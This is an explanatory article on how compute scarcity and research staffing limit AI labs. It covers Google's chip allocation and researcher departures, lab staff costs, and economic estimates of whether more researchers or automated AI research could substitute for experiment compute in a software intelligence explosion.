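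The priorities also affect what researchers propose. Dai said that people who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that some researchers at the top labs work on language models even when their real interests are in other areas. Researchers who join the big training run get compute and promotions, while others may get no accelerators.

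Google's search business uses the same chips, and its cloud business rents them out. By spring 2026 the cloud business had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, nearly double the previous quarter's figure. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors" inside Google, and that a speculative project has a hard time competing with a paying customer.

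The Wall Street Journal's October report, carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who say that Google co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process and moves compute to projects he thinks are important. They also say that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has been frustrated by how little compute goes to long-term research.

Google told Bloomberg it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to the most important priorities and balances the needs of customers and users against long-term investment in research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that company leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. This doesn't contradict the researchers, because DeepMind can have enough chips for Gemini while people with other ideas have very few.

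### The researchers who left

In the summer of 2025 Dai photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning, but neither Gemini nor rival models could answer. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he wouldn't get enough compute for it at Google. So he left and founded a startup, Elorian, to build it.

Goldie's case is unusual because Google offered her more compute to try to keep her. She left anyway to start a company with a colleague, Azalia Mirhoseini. The company raised $335 million, and Goldie says it has found about as much compute as Google had offered her. Chips were evidently available for her work to someone willing to pay. A startup only has to rent chips and can count on keeping the ones it has paid for, whereas a project inside Google has to persuade managers that it deserves chips more than Gemini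 or a cloud customer does.

The best-known departure is that of Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought him back from his own startup, and he became one of the leaders of Gemini. Less than two years later, the Journal reports, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI, where he now leads research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. The Journal gives the order of these events but doesn't say that he left because of the cut.

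These accounts are good evidence that compute was scarce for some kinds of work at Google, but much weaker evidence that the shortage slowed the research Google cared about most. Several of the former employees Bloomberg named now run startups that benefit if investors and recruits believe big companies give good ideas too few chips. When Google turned down a project like Dai's or paused others for a quarter, the chips went to something else, often Gemini, which may have progressed faster as a result. Even Shazeer's team lost its compute to another Google project, which may have been more important.

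Google hasn't published information on how long Gemini's own experiments waited for chips or whether the delays changed what the team could try. Without it, one can't show that the priority research was slowed. Hassabis's remark early in 2026 that the shortage constrained research "a little bit" is about the closest evidence available, and he was speaking for the company.

Ioannis Antonoglou's complaint is harder to dismiss because he was working on Gemini. He thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, in which a lab refines a model after its main training. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning would be the next big advance, and they left in 2024 to found ReflectionAI. OpenAI then released o1, the first reasoning model, and several other labs followed within months, as Epoch AI notes. Such models typically take a lot of reinforcement learning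 to develop. Antonoglou is speaking with hindsight, and his company depends on the same idea. But if he is right, Google's choice delayed work that soon became a priority everywhere, and more chips for post-training in 2024 might have saved the company some months.

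## What research staff contribute and why adding people has limits

Antonoglou was complaining about judgement as much as chips. Google had plenty of accelerators, and someone had to decide which research should get them. Labs pay researchers to make such decisions well, but also to do a lot of work that many more people could do.

### Which parts of the work are scarce

Writing code is one of the easier parts of AI research to hire for, because a good software engineer can learn it without years in the field. Labs also now need less human time for it. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

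Few people know how to monitor a large training run. Only a few companies have clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators, so not many engineers have seen how runs on them go wrong. Still, much of what these engineers know is rules of thumb that they can teach to a colleague.

To design a test, researchers must decide what to compare, what to hold constant and how small a model they can use. Scientists from other fields already know a good deal about this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in November 2024 that his company had focused on hiring experienced people from top companies and "theoretical physicists who learn fast", according to Contrary Research.

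Choosing questions and interpreting results both depend on research taste, which is harder to hire for. People probably acquire it mainly by predicting how experiments will turn out and learning from their mistakes. They can do this with little compute on small models, but the lessons don't always hold for large ones. Taste for large models takes experience with near-frontier experiments, which only a handful of labs can run. So the number of people who have that taste today depends partly on how many chips labs had a few years ago. Some of their experience also goes out of date as the models change.

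Research taste is also hard to recognise in an interview. A researcher with two famous successes may have excellent taste, or may have had good colleagues and some luck.

Finally, someone has to coordinate the teams so that they share results and don't repeat each other's experiments. Labs can hire experienced managers, but a manager who can't tell a promising project from a weak one will struggle to divide the chips between projects. Unlike the other kinds of work, coordination takes up a larger share of everyone's time as the lab grows.

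Better taste in choosing experiments could help the invented lab as much as running more of them. Suppose that only 60% of the 100 experiments its staff prepare each week are informative, which gives the lab 60 informative experiments. It could reach 72 by preparing 20 more experiments and using all its chips, or by choosing better, so that 72 of the original 100 were informative. Once all the chips are in use, only the second option remains.

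### Staff have grown more slowly than compute

Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, according to Pasricha in The Information's *Pro Weekly* newsletter. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Its headcount therefore about tripled each year. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February. Press reports suggest that its staff has since grown about 70% a year, although market-research firms give headcounts about twice those in the press.

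These figures cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, and good public counts of researchers alone are hard to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025) had the same difficulty in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their headcounts for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't separate research staff from operations and product staff, so they assumed that research staff's share of the total stayed constant. That share may have fallen, because a company that goes from very few customers to billions of dollars in revenue probably has to hire sales and support staff faster than researchers.

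Spending on compute has grown faster than staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It has increased fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (November 2026). Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, or about $1.4 million per employee at the end of the year. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $7.5 million per employee at the end of the quarter.

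A dollar also buys more computation as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power grew about fourfold each year because the hardware became more efficient. Some of the extra compute went to serving customers, so each researcher's share may have grown much less.

### What staff cost compared with R&D compute

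The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai give the clearest comparison of compute and staff spending. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff in the first nine months of 2025. For Z.ai, the ratio was about two and a half to one in the first half of that year.

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except compute for serving customers. The estimate relied on press reports of the company's projections from that December, and the actual costs were higher. Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so it must have spent about $12.65 billion. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that $7.3 billion of this went on compute. That leaves $5.35 billion for staff and everything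 else, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure.

More recent figures separate staff from other costs. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees cost it $1.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier. The total for the first nine months was $4.8 billion, so staff cost about $3.1 billion in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the same half-year Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. R&D compute, defined this broadly, therefore cost at least 1.9 times as much as the entire staff, and the ratio to research staff alone was higher.

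However, these accounts probably understate what Anthropic pays its people. About $1.1 billion of the third-quarter figure was stock, but Anthropic had also promised employees shares whose cost it would start to record only once it listed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* puts that unrecorded cost at $23.7 billion at the end of June, to be spread over an average of about 2.1 years, or very roughly $11 billion a year on top of salaries. Staff would then no longer be a minor expense, though compute, at close to $40 billion a year, would still cost far more.

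### Why doubling the staff doesn't double progress

If a lab doubles its research staff, some of the new people will duplicate others' work. Two teams may unknowingly test the same idea or work for a week on the same bug. The lab has presumably also given its existing researchers the most promising questions, so the new researchers get less promising ones.

Researchers also have to tell each other what they are doing. Growing from 50 researchers to 100 raises the number of possible pairs from 1,225 to 4,950. Labs organise people into teams so that most pairs never need to talk, but someone then has to notice when one team's result makes another team's project pointless.

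New hires take time to become useful, and they learn by asking experienced colleagues, who then get less of their own work done. A company that grows very fast may not have enough experienced people to ask. At least four out of five people working at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months, since it had only about 940 employees at the start of that period. Many of them will have brought experience from other labs, but they still had to learn Anthropic's code and what it had already tried. Amodei said in 2024 that the company had deliberately slowed its hiring to keep up the quality of its staff, but hiring evidently sped up again soon afterward.

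Some steps also have to follow one another. A project that needs ten experiments in sequence, each with two days of thinking and a five-day run, takes 70 days. With twice as many researchers, the lab can run a second project alongside it, but the first still takes about 70 days. If the same researchers could think twice as fast, the first project would take 60 days. Adding researchers and speeding them up therefore have different effects, which a simple count of research labour does not distinguish.

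Economists often combine all these losses in one formula:

effective labour = (number of researchers)^λ

The power λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. If it were 1, doubling the staff would double the effective labour. At 0.8, doubling the staff gives 1.74 times as much effective labour. At 0.5, it gives 1.41 times as much, and a lab needs four times the staff to double its effective labour.

Suppose the invented lab has 50 researchers, who prepare its 100 experiments a week. To prepare the 120 that its chips can run, it needs 20% more effective labour. With λ at 1, it would have to hire 10 people. With λ at 0.5, it would need 1.2² = 1.44 times its current staff, or 72 researchers, which means hiring 22. If it grew to 100 researchers, they could prepare 141 experiments a week, but the chips could still run only 120, so the backlog would grow by 21 a week.

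Nobody knows the right value of λ for an AI lab. Whitfill and Wu include a similar power in their model, but they apply it to all research effort, including chips, and assume only that it is no greater than 1. They couldn't have estimated it from their data, because it drops out of the equation they used. λ must also vary with the work, since twenty people who all want to change the same training run get in each other's way far more than twenty people who each clean a different data set.

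### The contest for senior researchers

If most added researchers contribute less than the ones before them, a lab has good reason to pay a lot for the few who might contribute more. Anthropic's prospectus describes competition for qualified staff as exceptionally intense and getting worse, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Base salaries for its staff software engineers, a senior grade, run from $350,000 to $850,000, excluding stock. Its third-quarter staff costs work out to about $1.3 million per employee per year.

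Some companies have bought businesses, or stakes in them, partly to hire particular people. In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Most of the best-known figures are hard to interpret as pay, though. Meta also got a large stake in a working business, and Google's $2.7 billion deal for Noam Shazeer also covered his startup's technology and some of his colleagues.

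Anthropic employees' stock gains are even weaker evidence of what their skills are worth. The Business Times reports that holders of the company's stock options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026. But these gains depend mostly on when someone joined, and administrative staff got stock too. Options that Anthropic had granted by the end of 2023 let employees buy shares for 52 cents on average, and the company later set its listing price at $83. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private companies' shares, pointed out that a very junior employee who joined early should end up richer than a senior recruit who joined just before the listing.

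### Whether high pay means that research taste is scarce

Labs probably pay researchers so much partly because few people have good research taste, but pay could also rise without taste becoming any rarer. Anthropic was spending at least $11.9 billion a year on R&D compute in the first half of 2026. If a researcher's judgement made even 1% of that compute twice as useful, it would be worth about $119 million a year to the company. The same judgement would be worth far less at a lab with a tenth of the chips. As labs buy more compute, they can therefore afford to pay more for the same skill.

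A lab may also want to keep a researcher away from its rivals. Having a model that nobody else can match is the most profitable position in the industry, and a lead of a few months can be worth billions. A lab might therefore pay for someone who adds little to its own research if that person would have helped a competitor catch up. If this were the main motive, labs wouldn't care much whether their expensive recruits had enough chips to work with. Google offered Anna Goldie more compute, which suggests that it also wanted her research. But Google reportedly cut the compute of one of Shazeer's teams, which points the other way. We can't conclude much about the industry from these two cases.

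Labs may also be paying for knowledge of a rival's methods. A researcher who has just left a leading lab knows which expensive experiments failed there, and a new employer could save a lot of chip time by not repeating them. The law protects trade secrets, but a researcher can't forget which directions looked hopeless. This knowledge loses its value within a year or two as methods change, whereas good taste should last longer. So if labs mainly wanted the knowledge, their offers would be highest for people who had just left a top lab and would fall quickly with time after that. Individual pay packages are mostly private, so outsiders can't check this.

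Famous researchers also help a company raise money. Investors can't easily assess research taste, so they judge by reputation and past employers. The company can spend the money on chips, so a famous recruit is valuable even if a lesser-known researcher would have chosen equally good experiments.

Leading AI labs are spending heavily on both researchers and chips. If only one of these limited their research, they would have little reason to spend more on the other. They seem to expect that more of either would help, at least if the researchers are good enough. But high pay alone doesn't show how far one could replace the other.

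### Chips as part of the job offer

Money may also become less effective at attracting people who are already wealthy. Amodei has reportedly worried that big payouts could make it harder for Anthropic to keep employees who are committed to its mission. Researchers who no longer need a salary may care more about running their own experiments than about a raise, as some of those who left Google did.

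It is harder for a lab to grow by hiring alone because each new researcher reduces the compute available per person. A hypothetical lab with 1,000 accelerators for experiments and 50 researchers has an average of 20 accelerators per researcher. If it doubles its staff without buying chips, the average falls to 10. The lab can then offer less compute to the next recruit, and its current staff have more reason to consider other offers.

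The disadvantage is greatest for labs that already had few chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Researchers at MiniMax and Zhipu can run fewer large experiments, so they get fewer chances to develop research taste for large models. Richer labs would most like to hire the ones who develop it anyway.

A lab's total number of chips can mislead a job candidate, as Google's example shows. A sensible candidate would ask how many chips the project can count on and whether it will keep them when the next big training run begins. A lab can't guarantee chips to every project, because each guarantee leaves fewer chips to move to whichever work turns out to be most promising.

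## How far more staff can make up for too few chips

A lab short of chips could try to get more out of the ones it has by adding researchers. How much this helps depends on how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. Forecasts about AI depend on this too. If labour can easily replace chips, AI systems that do researchers' work could greatly speed up progress even if labs get no more chips. If it can't, most of the extra labour will be spent waiting for experiments.

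### The CES function

The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, puts this into numbers:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research, L is research labour and C is experiment compute. For simplicity, all three equal 1 for the lab today, so Y = 2 means twice today's pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters relative to compute. The number r, which can't exceed 1, determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1/(1 − r).

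Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, so a = 0.5, and the lab gets ten times the labour but no more chips.

| | r | σ | Pace with ten times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | infinite | 5.5 | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| Complements | −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.45 | 5.66 |
| Strict complements | minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 |

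With perfect substitutes, Y is just the average of 10 and 1. The formula doesn't work at r = 0 itself, but as r gets close to 0 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = L^0.5 × C^0.5, which gives the square root of 10. For r = −0.4 the calculation is

Y = [0.5 × 10^(−0.4) + 0.5 × 1^(−0.4)]^(−2.5) = (0.199 + 0.5)^(−2.5) = 2.45.

With strict complements, Y equals the scarcer input, so the extra labour achieves nothing.

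The pace has a ceiling, shown in the last column, whenever r is below 0. As L grows, the labour term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, leaving only the 0.5 for compute. At r = −0.4, the pace can't exceed 0.5^(−2.5) = 5.66, however much labour the lab adds. Under Cobb-Douglas there is no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by only 3.16.

One can also solve the formula for the labour a lab needs to keep its pace after losing chips. The invented lab, for example, had to give up a quarter of its experiment accelerators when its customers' needs doubled.

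| Chips the lab has left | Perfect substitutes | Cobb-Douglas | r = −0.4 | Strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 1.25 times the labour | 1.33 times | 1.38 times | impossible |
| Half | 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | impossible |
| A quarter | 1.75 times | 4 times | 29 times | impossible |
| A tenth | 1.9 times | 10 times | impossible | impossible |

The first three columns differ little for a small loss of chips but greatly for a large one. At r = −0.4, no amount of labour can make up for the loss once the lab has less than about 18% of its chips. People who agree about what a few more researchers would add today can therefore still disagree sharply about what a million AI researchers would add.

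These figures are for effective labour. If λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work and coordination, is 0.5, getting 2.6 times the effective labour takes nearly seven times as many people, so the invented lab would need about 340 researchers instead of 50 to make up for losing half its chips.

### Estimating the elasticity from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI labs. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year, and 11 of them are for DeepMind.

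Their method relies on prices. It assumes that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wants to do. When chips get cheaper relative to people, the lab should use more chips per person, and by how much depends on σ:

ln(C/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

C is the lab's research compute, H its headcount, w the average wage and p the price of a unit of computation. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computation. If σ is 1, compute per employee also doubles, and the chips' share of the budget stays the same. If σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples, and the chips' share rises. If σ is 0, compute per employee doesn't change, and the chips' share falls because computation is now cheaper relative to staff.

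Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and training compute from Epoch AI's list of notable models. They took average wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years from financial statements, and filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced computation at cloud rental rates for the GPUs each lab was probably using at the time. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much on it as on training compute, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024.

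The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a doubling of wages relative to chip prices goes with about six times as much compute per employee.

Their alternative model assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which take more compute as the largest models grow. It replaces research compute with the number of these experiments a lab can run:

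E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x is how many times smaller than the largest training run a test can be and still teach researchers what they need. If a run a thousandth the size is enough, x is 1,000. In this model the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for strict complements.

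The two models lead to opposite conclusions from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when one input can easily replace another. But the largest training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even though each unit of computation cost less. Labs that spend a growing share of their budget on something whose price is rising probably can't do without it.

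Whitfill and Wu also calculated wider errors from simulations, 0.66 for the baseline and 0.42 for the near-frontier model. Even with these, a conventional 95% range stays above 1 for the baseline and below 1 for near-frontier experiments. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about which model is right. They then varied the data and the method:

| Version | σ, baseline (standard error) | σ, near-frontier (standard error) |
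|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to predict the price ratio | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row accounts for the possibility that a third factor, such as researchers becoming more productive, could raise both wages and the use of chips. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the near-frontier column, but in the baseline column, changing how compute prices are calculated is alone enough to bring σ below 1, which makes chips and staff weak complements instead of substitutes.

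### Problems with both estimates

The assumption about research compute is a serious problem for the near-frontier estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments in the data stays the same whatever happens to their price, which is how a strict complement would behave. The estimate then depends on whether labs changed their headcount as prices moved, after allowing for the growth in training compute. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor everywhere does no harm, because it only changes the constant in the equation. But Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed much over time.

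A related weakness of the baseline is that its growth in "research compute" is really growth in training compute, which labs increased mainly because larger models worked better. They would have done much of this at any plausible wage. The baseline also seems to leave out something important. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This makes the baseline less credible, but the alternative could be wrong too.

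People who commented on an early version doubted that labs choose the cheapest mix of chips and staff. One guessed that Anthropic's output would rise by about 50% if it doubled its researchers but by only 18% if it doubled its chips, although it spends more on chips. Those guesses may be off, but labs often can't get the chips they want at the listed price, and they can't absorb new staff quickly. The ratio of chips to people therefore partly reflects what a lab could get that year. Big buyers may also pay less than the rental rate for chips.

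Another commenter pointed out that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, on top of any fall in chip prices. If the true price of an experiment fell faster than the measured price, labs responded less strongly to each percentage point of decline, and the baseline overstates σ.

The estimates also treat all labour as the same. In the years they cover, labs could hire more people, but not people who thought ten times as fast. Faster or better researchers may make up for a shortage of chips more easily than additional ones do, but 27 observations of headcount and pay can't show whether this is true.

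Later work still relies on this study, more for lack of alternatives than for the quality of its data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites it for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour.

### What the elasticity means for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without additional hardware. Whitfill and Wu worked out when one could happen, using this equation:

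growth in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of a lab's algorithms, and θ (theta) is a constant. F, the output of the CES function, is the combined labour and compute devoted to research. The power φ (phi) reflects whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ again allows for losses when people work in parallel. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labour grows with A.

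If σ is above 1, this extra labour keeps adding to F, and progress explodes if φ + λ is greater than 1. The condition is stricter in the Cobb-Douglas case, because λ is scaled by labour's weight. If σ is below 1, the chips set an upper limit on F. An explosion would then require φ alone to be above 1, in which case a fixed team of humans could also have produced one. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

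Compute aside, the conditions for an intelligence explosion look favourable. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort in three areas of AI. Returns above 1 mean that progress would accelerate after full automation. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months. They call the evidence on compute mixed. Based on limited data, they think an explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether experiments do.

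A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's early version pointed out that more efficient software could get around the ceiling. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs grow together, so it no longer matters much whether they are complements, and the condition for an explosion is again that φ + λ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu accepted this argument for ordinary experiments. It fails for near-frontier experiments if the lab uses its better algorithms to train more capable models on the same compute, because tests of those models then need as much compute as before. A lab could avoid this for a while by holding the capability of its models fixed and training them with less and less compute.

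### Factories and AI labs

Before Whitfill and Wu, the debate relied on figures from other industries. Epoch AI argued that inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy, and probably do in AI research too. It cited as an example Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to an r of roughly −0.4. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but thought a value like this would stop a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

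Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, responded to Epoch AI's tenfold limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He couldn't tell where the limit came from, so he reconstructed the argument from the CES ceiling, which is about 6 at r = −0.4. He had heard that estimates of r for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights on chips and staff, those estimates imply that the highest possible pace of AI progress is between 2 and 100 times today's.

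Several of his points are reasons to distrust any estimate taken from factories, which is hard to get right even for factories themselves. Such estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. No one has tested the CES function over such a range. These are good reasons to be less sure of r = −0.4, but they don't favour a higher value over a lower one.

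Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to r = 0. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that businesses can't do much with extra workers at first, but eventually find methods that suit their new mix of workers and machines. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise research in days or weeks, so the long-run value might apply almost immediately. This assumes that research can be done with far fewer chips per idea, and that finding out how doesn't take months of experiments.

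A stronger point is that factory data only measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times faster. If that is even half right, labs with better judgement can get much more out of the same chips, which fits with how much labs pay for research taste.

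Davidson then argues that research needs experiments and only needs compute to run them, so more efficient algorithms provide more of both inputs. He answers the objection that only near-frontier experiments count by arguing that the world can run fewer of these than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. A critic pointed out that the number may not have fallen within a single lab. A lab that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. Davidson's impression was that labs had increased the size of their training runs faster than their total compute, but he wasn't confident.

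Davidson gives a lot of weight to the ceilings themselves. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers couldn't speed up AI progress at least tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't reach thirtyfold. They could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and run them at smaller scales, and much of this has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But this comes close to assuming the answer, since the two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low one.

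His last point, which he ranks as most important, is that AI can improve in several ways, and it is enough for one of them to work without large experiments. Labs might extrapolate from small runs, write better software around existing models, or have the models generate their own training data. A single CES function doesn't capture this, because a lab can move its effort to whichever method needs the fewest chips. Whether those methods can produce enough progress is an empirical question. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest algorithmic advances so far took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

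Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone will make training compute at least 100,000 times as effective within a year. He thinks a shortage of compute would probably not prevent the early stages of this improvement, because values of r between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. But with equal weights on labour and compute, a hundred times the labour makes the pace of research 10 times today's at r = 0 and 6 times at r = −0.2. With a thousand times the labour, the pace is 32 times today's at r = 0 and 10 times at r = −0.2.

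### Compute has grown much faster than research labour

Past growth in compute and labour is another way to test r. One of Davidson's readers estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current boom. The same reader estimated that research labour had grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If r had been −0.4 throughout, such uneven growth should have left one of the inputs almost worthless.

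With the lower figure for labour, compute per unit of labour has grown 100,000-fold. If the two inputs matter equally today, compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the world's AI researchers would have sped up progress by only 0.6%. If they mattered equally in 2012 instead, doubling compute now would speed up progress by only 0.6%, and labs would be wasting most of their money. Neither result is believable. An elasticity of substitution this low also implies that labs should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has grown.

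Davidson accepted that this argument counts against a low r when the input is raw compute, but pointed out that it is much weaker when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which he defined as those using 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. He guessed that the number of these a lab can run has stayed about the same or fallen slightly over the past decade. Effective research labour, after allowing for duplication and less able recruits, may have grown only about tenfold. If r = −0.4 and labour and experiments were equally important at the start, doubling labour would have added 38% to the pace of research then and would still add about 20% now. This version also explains the spending, since a lab has to buy far more compute to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments.

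So Davidson's reply ends up defending the position he was arguing against. He doubts that position for another reason, which a critic illustrated with an imaginary company. The company has OpenAI's chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. If better researchers help that much up to the present human level, it would be odd for the benefit to stop just above that level.

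The near-frontier version implies that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, but real researchers keep asking for more. Davidson considers this example probably the strongest argument against that version, though not a decisive one. Real labs choose how many chips to buy, and a lab with many idle chips would buy fewer and hire more people. It would therefore be less of a coincidence than it seems if labs sit near the point where both chips and staff matter.

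In 2026, a reader told Anson Ho of Epoch AI that experiment compute would obviously be a bottleneck. Ho replied that one can't just say yes and move on, because what matters is how large the effect is. That seems right, since a bottleneck that capped research at 5 times today's pace would have very different consequences from one that capped it at 100 times.

### What researchers expected

Researchers who run experiments have a better sense of this than outsiders, although they also have to guess. The five whom Forethought interviewed imagined digital copies of a lab's staff doing 900 times as much mental work as the originals. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies. Their overall range of 2 to 20 times faster hides large disagreements:

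| Researcher | Guess about AI progress | Implied speed-up | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' progress in 2 years; 30 years' in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 times | more than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 years | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years' progress in about 4 months; 10 years' in 3 to 4 years | 10 times, then about 3 | "massively speeds things up" |
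| 5 | 3 years' progress in 1 year; 10 years' in 1 to 2 | 3 to 10 times | 15–20% |

The last column covers only the experimental part of a project. The differences there are striking because the researchers were describing their own kind of work. They disagreed just as much about whether better priorities would help. Researcher 3 thought that assigning people and chips more sensibly could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, while researcher 4 said it didn't matter very much. Only researcher 4 clearly expected the speed-up to fade over a longer period, which would happen if the copies soon ran out of ideas they could test with little compute.

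With equal weights, a 900-fold increase in labour gives a speed-up of 2 at r = −1 and 20 at r = −0.07. All the guesses in that range therefore imply complements, some strong and some very weak. But the equal weights are an assumption. A Cobb-Douglas function with a weight on labour between 0.1 and 0.44 fits the same guesses and puts no ceiling on the speed-up. The interviews are evidence that extra labour would run into strongly diminishing returns, but they can't show whether the speed-up has a ceiling.

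On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2024, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, estimated the effect of adding chips rather than staff. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how much more effective Douglas would be with ten times the chips for his experiments. Douglas guessed that the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster". By the usual calculation, that is an elasticity of about 0.7 (log 5 ÷ log 10), though Patel called it 0.5. At 0.7, doubling the compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7).

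This 0.7 measures how strongly the pace responds to compute alone, whereas the 0.7 for American factories measures how easily labour replaces capital. In a Cobb-Douglas function, Douglas's guess implies a weight of 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on labour. Ten times the labour would double the pace, and 900 times the labour would make it 7.7 times as fast, well within the range from the interviews. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since Douglas was giving an offhand estimate and had worked mainly on making models run efficiently.

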